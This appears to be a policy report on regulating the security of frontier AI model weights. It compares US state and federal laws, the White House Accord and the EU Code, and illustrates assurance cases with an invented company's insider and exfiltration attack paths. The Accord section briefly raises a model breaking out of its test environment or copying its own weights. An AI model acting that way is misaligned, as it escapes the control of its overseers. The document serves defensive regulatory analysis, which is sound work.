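A comparison with competitors is practical because a judge can compare two protocols more easily than assess one in isolation, but it is less useful if the whole industry is behind. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm because its boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, since an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. SB 1047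 made the comparison relevant but not conclusive, which allowed for the same conclusion about AI companies.

If a violation caused injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also have sued for damages.

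Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. As a result, no court had to decide what reasonable security for model weights means.

### Following one's own framework

California adopted a less demanding law, SB 53, a year later. It has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on "large" developers, which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or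 outsiders. SB 53 covers tampering as well as theft, but it does not specify which attackers the developer must be able to stop or how well.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General has to prove only that the company failed to do what it promised, which is much easier than proving that its security was unreasonable. This avoids most of the notice problem in *Wyndham*, because a company would struggle to argue that it had no notice of a rule it wrote itself.

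The disadvantage is that SB 53 can punish a careful company and spare a careless one. A developer that promises that two people will approve every request to read its weights breaks the law if it once lets a request through with a single approval. A developer that promises "access controls in line with industry practice" may not break the law even if it lets dozens of people read its weights without approval, which makes them much easier to steal. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to promise less and use general terms.

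Having to publish the framework limits this somewhat. Journalists, customers and competitors can criticise a weak framework, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. But a public framework will leave out many details of the company's security. SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's requirement that an outsider be able to tell whether the developer followed its rules, and it does not require an audit.

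The fine is also small for the companies concerned. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. If a promised security measure costs $40 million a year, a company that cares only about money might break its promise and pay the fine. It might still comply because a public lawsuit would damage its reputation.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. Kodama and Chen note two remaining differences: New York requires more detailed frameworks, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's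 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

RAISE also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports. This could matter in practice because the department already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and insurers, so its staff have experience examining companies' security. In California, by contrast, developers send incident reports to an emergency management agency.

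According to Broadband Breakfast, Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, starting in 2028. These audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they do not strengthen a weak one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would add a judgement about whether the framework is good enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It would sort developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations by their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

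"Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would have to publish and follow a framework that explains, as in California, how they protect their weights. But an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would first issue regulations with minimum requirements for these frameworks, and would review them every year. The regulations might prevent a developer from choosing a very low level of security.

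Large developers would also pay an outside auditor each year to check whether they had "substantially complied" with the framework. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, although the developer could require the auditor to read the records on site and take no copies. The auditor's report would describe each material departure from the framework and the reason for it.

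"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would assess whether the framework and the developer's practices are adequate, and report to the Under Secretary and the developer at least every six months. If it recommended corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether it thought the response was enough.

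The developer would choose its own verifier, so the verifier might hesitate to criticise a client. The bill counters this mainly by putting the verifier's licence at risk. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if a model that the verifier approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives the verifier a strong reason to report its doubts. The threat of lawsuits is much weaker, because victims could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

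The standard verifiers would apply is weaker than it first appears. Under the FRONTIER Act, protection would be acceptable if it ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will bring benefits of $20 billion, that the expected harm from its theft is $2 billion, and that a security measure costing $100 million would halve that harm. The cost-benefit analysis in *Wyndham* favours the measure, because it prevents $1 billion of harm for $100 million. Under the bill's test, the developer could omit it, because the benefits already exceed the risk tenfold. The more useful a model is, the less security the test requires, although useful models are often the ones thieves most want. The Under Secretary could correct this by writing stricter minimum requirements, but amending the definition would be better.

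Selecting developers by their finances also leaves a gap. A company that spends $3 billion over three years could train a very dangerous model, and nobody would have to assess whether its security was adequate. The auditor would check only whether it had followed its own framework.

The FRONTIER Act would set stricter rules than California's SB 53 for reporting the theft of a model's weights. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer does not have to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours. This is a large improvement, because a report is much more useful for preventing harm if it arrives before the harm occurs.

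Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $10 million a day for defying such an order. An order would have to describe the dangerous practices "with reasonable particularity", give the conditions for lifting it and, where the developer could remedy the danger, explain how. It could, for example, prohibit the use of a model until the developer installs specified security measures. An order this specific would probably survive the objection that defeated the FTC in *LabMD*. But poor security alone would rarely create an imminent catastrophic risk, so this power would be little help in routine cases.

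The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package of AI bills might be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

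The bill will probably look different by then. The July text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as its targets. On 19 November Trahan published the outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outline would also let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, so the government would have a say in whether security is sufficient. The full text had not appeared by the end of November.

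### The White House Accord

While Congress debates, the federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent auditor or evaluator check the same thing, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

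The Accord barely covers the security of weights. Its first layer mentions cybersecurity only as one of the areas in which companies should monitor what their models can do. The clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That would cover a model that breaks out of its test environment, and arguably one that copies its own weights. None of the four layers mentions theft of weights by an outsider or employee, so a company could carry out the whole Accord without asking its auditor to examine how it protects its weights.

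On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting the Accord into practice, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee will "aim" to have met to review compliance. The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before they have written the standards those auditors will apply. An experienced auditor could help draft better standards in that month, but it would then be assessing work it had helped design.

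In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) criticises the Accord for not specifying who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might accept a narrow brief and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, and reports that state what the assessor did not examine.

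Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited security and AI assessments. Strict qualification rules would bring the company business and keep out some competitors, so Desai is not a neutral judge of how strict they should be. The underlying criticism is still correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the Accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Accord leaves standards to regular meetings between the companies. The FRONTIER Act would settle several of Desai's points, since it forbids financial ties between developers and their auditors and requires a licence for the organisations that judge adequacy.

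The Accord creates no legal obligations, although Trump called it morally binding. If a signatory ignored it after publicly claiming to comply, the FTC might be able to argue that the company had deceived consumers, because Section 5 prohibits deceptive practices as well as unfair ones. The FTC made that kind of claim against Wyndham, alleging that its privacy policy overstated its security.

### What each law requires

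The table below compares these laws with the EU AI Act.

| Law | Disclose security measures? | Justify them? | Outside audit? | Who judges whether security is sufficient? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No general duty to publish | Yes, if a regulator or court asks | No general duty | Data protection regulators and courts | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 32; double for breaching the GDPR's basic security principle |
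| FTC Act, Section 5 | No | Only in defence against a claim | Only if an order requires it | FTC and courts | Generally none for a first violation; civil penalties for disobeying an order |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Redacted protocol to the public; full version to the Attorney General on request | Yes, in a yearly signed statement | Yearly | Courts, in a case brought by the Attorney General | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, plus damages |
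| SB 53 (California) | Yes, in a public framework | Only changes to the framework | No | Nobody; the Attorney General enforces the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE (New York, from 2027) | Yes, in more detail than in California | No general duty | No | Nobody; the state enforces disclosure and reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill), large developers | Yes, in a public framework | Only changes to the framework | Yearly, on compliance with the framework | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements | $1 million per violation per day |
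| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The same, plus redacted assessment reports | Must answer the verifier's recommendations | The same, plus an assessment of adequacy at least every six months | A licensed verification organisation | $1 million per violation per day |
| White House Accord | No | To its own board committee | Yes, but without rules on who may do it | The company, its auditor and its board | None |
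| EU AI Act | To the AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes | No general duty | AI Office, subject to the Court of Justice | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

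## What would an adequate justification contain?

The AI Act and the Code require a developer to explain why its security is sufficient, but neither describes a good explanation. Engineers in older industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, have written such explanations for decades, and much of their method suits AI security.

### Why a list of controls is not an argument

Suppose a developer reports that it requires a second person to approve access to its weights and that it hired testers who failed to break in. The weights could still be easy to steal. An administrator may be able to switch off the approval system, and the testers may have spent three days on the company's website. The developer has not given reasons to think that these measures would stop the attackers in question.

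An assurance case is a structured argument that justifies security measures. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) describes its parts. The case starts from a broad claim, such as "this system is secure", which the writer breaks down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The writer also states the context, including what "secure" means for this system, and the assumptions, for instance that the company has identified all relevant threats.

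A company might make the narrow claim that a technician who steals a disk cannot read the weights on it. The argument is that the disk holds only encrypted files and the key is always on another machine. The evidence is a scan of the disk and a test in which experts tried to read it. A good case also records the doubts that could defeat the claim, which engineers call defeaters. For example, a server that crashes might save its memory, including the key, to the disk. The company has to rule this out or withdraw the claim.

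Writers of assurance cases sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for AI models for this omission, because it goes straight from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A test result supports such a claim only if the test resembles what a real attacker would do, and the writers have to argue that it does.

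Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed. Security cases are newer and less proven. Mohamad and colleagues cite ISO/SAE 21434, a road-vehicle standard then about to be published, which requires manufacturers to produce "cybersecurity cases". But the 51 papers they reviewed offered little practical help with building and maintaining a case, and did little to validate the methods they proposed. Fewer than a quarter had an author from industry.

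AI developers and researchers have taken up safety cases since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute researches them. Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, object that most of this work only justifies releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence.

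Their objection applies strongly to security, because a thief can copy a partly trained model months before its release. The Code requires protection throughout the model's lifecycle, but the Model Report is not due until release. A company that first works out its argument for that report will have protected the model for months without knowing whether its measures were enough.

### The British nuclear model

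British inspectors use the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) to assess the security plans of nuclear sites. Before the regulator introduced the principles in 2017, regulation essentially gave operators a checklist, according to Lancaster University's *Independent Review of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's Security Assessment Principles*. Operators now choose their own measures and must show that these achieve the required outcome.

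A government document called the design basis threat describes the insiders and outsiders that a nuclear site must withstand. The outcome the site must achieve depends on how much harm the theft or sabotage of its material would cause. Under the Code, by contrast, an AI company decides which attackers to include beyond the minimum and how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office therefore has to judge the company's security goal as well as its measures, which makes the Office's task harder than a nuclear inspector's.

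Nuclear inspectors examine an operator's claims, arguments and evidence, and expect to be able to trace each claim through the arguments to the evidence. The operator must identify where its plan is optimistic or uncertain, as well as where it is strong or deliberately cautious. The Code has no such rule for security measures. The AI Office could adopt the nuclear rule without adding much burden, because a competent security team already knows where its defences are weakest.

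The Office for Nuclear Regulation also considers how operators write their plans. People who did not write the plan should review it, looking for defects in the process as well as the text. Operators should guard against tight deadlines, commercial pressure and incentive schemes, which can lead to incomplete plans. They should not use a plan to justify decisions they have already made. An AI company that writes its justification in the last fortnight before a launch will struggle to meet any of these expectations.

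The added paperwork cost the nuclear industry fairly little. The UK government's *New Internal Guidance Security Assessment Principles* assumed that each business would need about 600 hours to update its plan, half of which it would have needed anyway, and put the total cost at £680,000. These businesses already had approved plans, so an AI developer starting from nothing would probably spend more. It may also find the work harder than expected. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that nuclear companies have reported sometimes struggling to show compliance with goals of this kind, and that the uncertainty can add cost and delay.

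### The payment-card model

PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle payment-card data, covers what a company must show when it replaces a listed measure with its own, a narrower problem that also arises under the Code. Version 4.0 introduced a "customised approach", under which a company does not have to follow the wording of a requirement if it meets the requirement's stated objective.

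*PCI DSS v4.0* (Goodspeed, 2022) requires the company to document its control, analyse the risks to show that the control protects at least as well as the original requirement, test it, and describe how it will keep the control effective. A separate assessor, who must not have helped design the control, then devises and carries out new tests.

PCI DSS also requires senior management to approve the documents and the company to repeat the risk analysis at least every 12 months (WithPCI, *12.3.2 A targeted risk analysis is performed for each PCI DSS requirement*). Companies that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use the customised approach (WithPCI, *Appendix D Customized Approach*).

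The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, recommends the customized approach only for organisations with strong risk management. In *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, it also warns that an assessor may be unable to validate a control if the documents are incomplete. The documents should make sense without unwritten background knowledge. This is also a useful test for a Model Report, because the official who reads it may never have spoken to the engineers.

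The Code requires much less than the PCI standard. It requires a written justification, but does not expressly require a test of the replacement control, approval by senior management or an independent assessor. A shop that replaces a control protecting customers' card numbers may therefore have to prove more than an AI developer that replaces one protecting its model weights. The AI Office could narrow this gap by asking signatories for the same documents a PCI assessor would expect.

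### The parts of a justification

The table below combines the two models into a list of what a developer's justification would contain. The last column shows how much of each part the Code expressly requires in Measures 7.2 and 7.3.

| Part | What it should contain | Required by Measures 7.2 and 7.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Assets and copies | Each version and copy of the model that the claim covers, and its location | No, although Appendix 4 requires an internal registry of copies |
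| Threat actors and their means | Who might attack, with what people, money, time and initial access | The actors, yes, in the Security Goal; their assumed means, no |
| Attack paths | The steps by which each actor could succeed | No |
| Measures matched to paths | What blocks or detects the attack on each path | All measures, how they meet the goal, and reasons for replacements; no matching to individual paths |
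| Evidence that each measure works | Tests and records, with their dates and limits | No |
| Common points of failure | Anything whose failure would disable several measures at once | No |
| Residual risk and who accepted it | What could still go wrong, and who decided to proceed | A justification of why the risk is acceptable and an account of how the company decided to proceed; no named person |
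| Conditions that would void the argument | Events after which the conclusion no longer holds | Yes, for the justification of the model's overall risk |
| Independent review | Who checked the argument, what they examined and what they found | No; Measure 7.4 requires companies to pass on available external reviews |

The Code thus calls for the start and end of the argument, but for much less of the reasoning that connects them. A company might claim that a general description of its measures explains "how" they meet the goal. The AI Office has a good answer, because under a recital in the Future of Life Institute's edition, signatories interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and an explanation without attack paths or evidence does little to assess or reduce systemic risk.

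#### Assets, attackers and paths

The claim covers only the copies on the company's list. Developers can easily forget checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training, and variants they have fine-tuned for a single customer. When the list leaves one out, someone could still steal the model even if the rest of the argument is sound.

The description of each attacker should include its resources, because "organised criminals" could be two people with a laptop or a well-funded group of 50. *PCI DSS 4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis*, a guide from the security company VikingCloud, says that under the payment-card standard, companies should assume a highly motivated and capable attacker. The description should also state whether attackers might cooperate. A criminal group with €1 million can afford to bribe an employee, so a company that considers criminals and insiders only separately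 has left out an obvious combination.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation defines an adversary path as an ordered series of actions that ends in theft or sabotage if the attacker completes it. Analysing security path by path shows where protection is weak. For example, a company may have ten measures against someone who breaks in from outside and only one against a researcher who already has access.

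#### Evidence and common points of failure

For each path, the company should give evidence that the measures would stop or detect the attack. It should also look for weaknesses that the measures share. Suppose that two controls each fail in 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attacker gets past both in 1% of attacks. But if both rely on the same login system, and an attacker taking over that system causes half of each control's failures, both fail in about 5% of attacks.

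#### Residual risk, expiry and review

Some risk always remains, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. In British safety regulation, companies must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues explain, a company may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Code uses its own test of acceptable risk. The British practice of recording who accepted the risk would be useful under either test, because a named executive is more likely to ask difficult questions before signing.

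Measure 8.1 of the Code partly addresses this. A company can satisfy it by making one senior executive, such as the head of research, responsible for managing the risk, and another, who does not run research or products, responsible for monitoring. The head of research will often want to launch the model, so the justification should record the second executive's opinion as well.

The conditions that would void the argument should be specific enough for someone to notice when one is met. For example, "a published method for extracting keys from the chips we use" is much better than "a significant change in the threat environment", which is too vague.

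Reviewers should make their own list of attack paths before they read the company's. Otherwise they may check the company's reasoning about each path it listed and miss the same paths the company missed.

### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented company with 900 employees. It is about to launch a model whose weights take up one terabyte, and its draft report makes this claim:

> No organised criminal group and no single malicious insider can obtain a usable copy of our model's weights.

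The ambition is realistic. Some developers commit to securing their model weights against crime syndicates and insiders (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

**Assets.** Larkfield's registry lists 12 copies, all in two buildings that the company owns. A search of its storage systems found no others.

Larkfield assumes its attackers are a group of ten experienced professionals with €1 million and six months, but no access to its systems at the start. It also considers an insider who acts alone and could be any employee or contractor, including an administrator. It has not considered an insider who works with criminals, or any attack by a state.

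**Paths, measures and evidence.** Larkfield identified three paths and outside reviewers added a fourth, through an emergency account.

| Attack path | Main measures | Evidence | Is the claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals take over an employee's computer and work their way to the weights | Access only from special terminals without email or web browsing; physical login keys; second approval | Ten hired testers tried for six months; they took over two office laptops but never reached the weights | Yes |
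| A technician removes a disk from a data centre | Encryption, with the keys on separate hardware | Testers with a disk and administrator rights on a storage server could not decrypt it | Yes |
| One of 40 researchers with approved access sends the weights out | Limit of 10 megabits a second on outgoing data; alerts | One exercise | Weakly |
| One of six engineers who maintain the access system uses its emergency account | Log of each use | None | No |

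#### The replaced control

The Code lists storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module chip in each server, to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and transport. Larkfield instead keeps its keys on two hardware security modules, which are separate, tamper-resistant devices. The modules release a key only to an approved server that has just proved which software it is running.

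Larkfield first argues that its replacement achieves this objective, because a stolen disk or server contains no key. The disk test supports this. It then compares the replacement with the listed chip, as a PCI assessor would expect, and finds one disadvantage: someone who controls the central modules gets the keys to all 12 copies, whereas someone who breaks into one server's chip gets only that server's keys. Larkfield therefore requires two of five security officers to be present before anyone can change the modules' settings. Testers confirmed that one officer alone could not change them.

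This justification is adequate because Larkfield addresses the objective, admits that the replacement creates a new risk, and describes what it did about that risk. If Larkfield had written only that hardware security modules are "industry-leading", the AI Office would have had good reason to reject the justification.

#### The weak evidence

The 40 researchers run their own code on servers that hold the decrypted weights. A second person approves their access, but a researcher could get approval for a genuine experiment and then misuse the access. Larkfield therefore relies on noticing a transfer of the weights during the roughly nine days it would take.

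In March, Larkfield tested this by sending out a harmless file of the same size. Its security team stopped the transfer after five hours, when about 2% of the file had left. But the team knew that an exercise would take place that week, and the file went to a single unfamiliar address at full speed. A careful thief would send the weights more slowly and disguise them as ordinary results.

One success also proves little statistically. A team that notices only half of all thefts has a 50% chance of passing a single test. A team that notices nine in ten has a 90% chance of passing one test but less than a 5% chance of passing 29 in a row. Larkfield would therefore need about 29 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that its team notices more than nine in ten thefts.

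The Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts performance tests for tasks that are hard to analyse on paper, such as guards' responses to an alarm. The sample must be large enough and represent the range of real conditions, and the operator must repeat the assessment periodically. Larkfield's exercise meets none of these conditions.

#### The unresolved doubt

Six engineers maintain the system that controls access to the weights. If it breaks at night, any of them can use an emergency account to bypass the second approval. The system logs each use, but the same six engineers run the server that stores the log and sends the alerts. One of them might be able to approve their own access, turn off the alerts and delete the log.

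Larkfield does not know whether this would work. The engineers believe a backup of the log would survive, but nobody has checked. The emergency account is also a common point of failure, because the approvals, alerts and log all depend on the same six people. Larkfield had counted these three as separate layers of protection in its draft.

#### Narrowing the claim

Larkfield now has to remove the parts of its claim that it cannot support:

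> A criminal group of about ten professionals, with €1 million, six months and no inside help, is unlikely to obtain a usable copy of the weights from our two buildings. A single insider without outside help is also unlikely to obtain one, unless that person is one of the 40 researchers with approved access or one of the six engineers who maintain the access system.

The revised claim uses "is unlikely to" instead of "cannot" because six months of failed attempts do not prove that an attack is impossible. It also no longer covers 46 people, who are only 5% of the staff but are the insiders best placed to steal the model.

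A developer could make the narrower claim honestly, but it would not satisfy the Code, whose minimum requirements cover the insiders with the most access. An executive cannot simply accept the risk either, because the risk must meet the company's own criteria for acceptability.

Larkfield has to improve its security. It can move the log to a server that another team runs and require two people to open the emergency account. Both changes are cheap and might take a few weeks. Better evidence about the researchers will take longer to gather. Until then, Larkfield could stop them from running their own code beside the weights, or it could delay the launch.

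The head of research then accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the chief risk officer, who has no role in research or products, records an opinion. They list four conditions that would void the argument: a copy missing from the registry, a serious flaw in the hardware security modules, a higher limit on outgoing data, and the public release of an AI model that can find flaws in Larkfield's terminals without expert help.

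Larkfield could have described its goal, listed all its measures and justified the replaced control without mentioning the announced exercise or the emergency account. On a narrow reading of Measure 7.3, that report would have been complete. To discover that the original claim was wrong, the AI Office would have needed to ask about evidence and common points of failure.

### Objections to assurance cases

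#### Confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is secure tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the verdict that it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

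The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has made the same criticism of safety cases in general. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. Even supporters of safety cases, such as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, consider the objection credible.

The usual remedy is to give someone the job of defeating the argument. Larkfield's reviewers found the emergency account because they were looking for a way in. Recording doubts also helps, since a document that lists none should make a reader suspicious. These steps reduce the bias without removing it, particularly if the company chooses and pays the reviewers. A company that wants to find itself secure can fill in a checklist just as selectively as it can write an argument, but an explicit argument at least gives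 an outsider reasoning to challenge.

#### Argument by volume

A company might hide a weak argument in thousands of pages. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

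This is a fair reply, but it describes safety cases at their best. The AI Office could make bad ones less likely by asking for a short main argument, perhaps ten pages, with references to the supporting records. It could also ask companies to put the weaknesses near the front. The introduction to Rolls-Royce SMR's *Generic Security Report*, the public security chapter for a planned nuclear reactor, has sections on working assumptions and on limitations and exclusions, so a reader can see what the argument leaves out before starting on the details.

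#### Attackers who adapt

Safety engineers mostly deal with hazards that do not react to precautions, such as metal fatigue. A thief, however, looks for the part that nobody inspected. An argument that covers four paths of attack may encourage an attacker to find a fifth, and a stolen copy of the argument would show an attacker the company's weaknesses. The British nuclear regulator removes the most sensitive annexes from the public version of its principles for this kind of reason.

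A developer can partly meet this objection by arguing from what all attackers must do, however they get in. Anyone who steals weights over a network has to transfer a very large file, so a reliable limit on outgoing data also works against attack paths that nobody has thought of. The developer should also treat its conclusion as temporary. Feakins and colleagues hold that testing should continue after a safety case is accepted, and nuclear operators may have to revise their plans when the government changes its description of the threat. AI developers will probably need to revise theirs more often, because AI is quickly making weaker attackers more capable.

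No one can show that a list of attack paths is complete. A careful company should say so and claim protection only against the paths it has examined and any others that the same measures would block.

#### Little proof that the method works

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms from the literature: engineers get too little guidance on building a good argument, assurance cases handle uncertainty poorly, and their value depends on the regulatory culture. Habli and colleagues add that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost, so assurance cases are not unusual in lacking this evidence.

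Some researchers have tried to deal with uncertainty by calculating how confident a reader should be in the conclusion. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any of these techniques gives trustworthy results in practice. The AI Office should therefore give no weight to a company's claim to be "97% confident" in its security unless the company can show where the number comes from. Larkfield's list of untested assumptions would be far more useful than such a figure.

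The hardest of these problems to fix is that the method depends on the regulator. If the regulator accepts every well-written report, a company gains little from admitting a weakness, and doing so may delay its launch while a rival that stays silent goes ahead. The method is still worth using, because a list of controls gives the AI Office almost nothing to test. But it will improve security only if the Office is willing to reject an argument and has staff who can find the gaps in it.

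## How have developers' published security claims held up?

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed security failures that occurred in 2026, but neither reported that anyone had reached its model weights. Most of the failures happened where their public claims about weights did not apply, such as in contractors' systems and outside test environments, so those claims remain largely untested.

The AI Office may be able to judge them better than the public can, because signatories of the Code send it unredacted reports.

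### Whom Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 under a standard that requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers attacks by activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use the same broad techniques against many targets. It excludes attacks by states that target Anthropic specifically, by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and by what Anthropic calls "sophisticated" insiders, who have access to the weights or can request it.

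Anthropic had just widened the exclusion of insiders. According to the change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised until 14 May 2025, days before the company activated the protections. Anthropic called the change a minor revision. It deserves credit for publishing the change, but the claim no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the weights. This made the claim much easier to meet just when the company had to meet it.

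Anthropic's reason for excluding states has changed too. In 2025 it argued that it did not need protection against them because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make those states much more dangerous. That was reasonable for a model whose main danger was helping people with basic training to make weapons, since a state that can run a targeted hacking operation probably doesn't need such help. But in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its models, Anthropic said that stopping such attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

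The second *Risk Report* followed in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic believes that no leading developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use newly discovered flaws. It expects this to get harder because new computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Stricter checks on customers also make the official service harder to misuse, which makes stealing a model more attractive.

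Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected to leaving state attackers out of scope for models this capable, and thought the theft of one unreleased internal model would be extremely bad. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the objection, because it describes the company's Mythos model as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's unpublished Security Goal may cover more than its public claim. If it doesn't, the AI Office should ask why the goal leaves out attackers the company expects.

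### The evidence Anthropic offers

In its 2025 report on activating these protections, Anthropic identified six routes of attack, including employees' devices, suppliers and cloud systems, and linked several controls to the route each was meant to block. This comes closer to justifying the controls than a list alone would.

Most of the evidence, however, concerned Anthropic's effort. The company had introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that its standard anticipated. Outside auditors reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements, and testers hired by the company simulated attacks. Anthropic did not publish what the auditors recommended, what the testers tried or whether they got in.

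Later disclosures suggest that some controls were less complete than a reader might have assumed. In October 2024, Anthropic outlined plans to remove persistent, high-level access to its model weights. In the spring of 2026, it was still reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These changes were part of a security effort that began in April, when Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

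None of this strictly contradicts the 2025 report, which called the limits on outgoing data preliminary. But when a company's security documents call a measure preliminary, a regulator should ask what is missing and when the company will add it.

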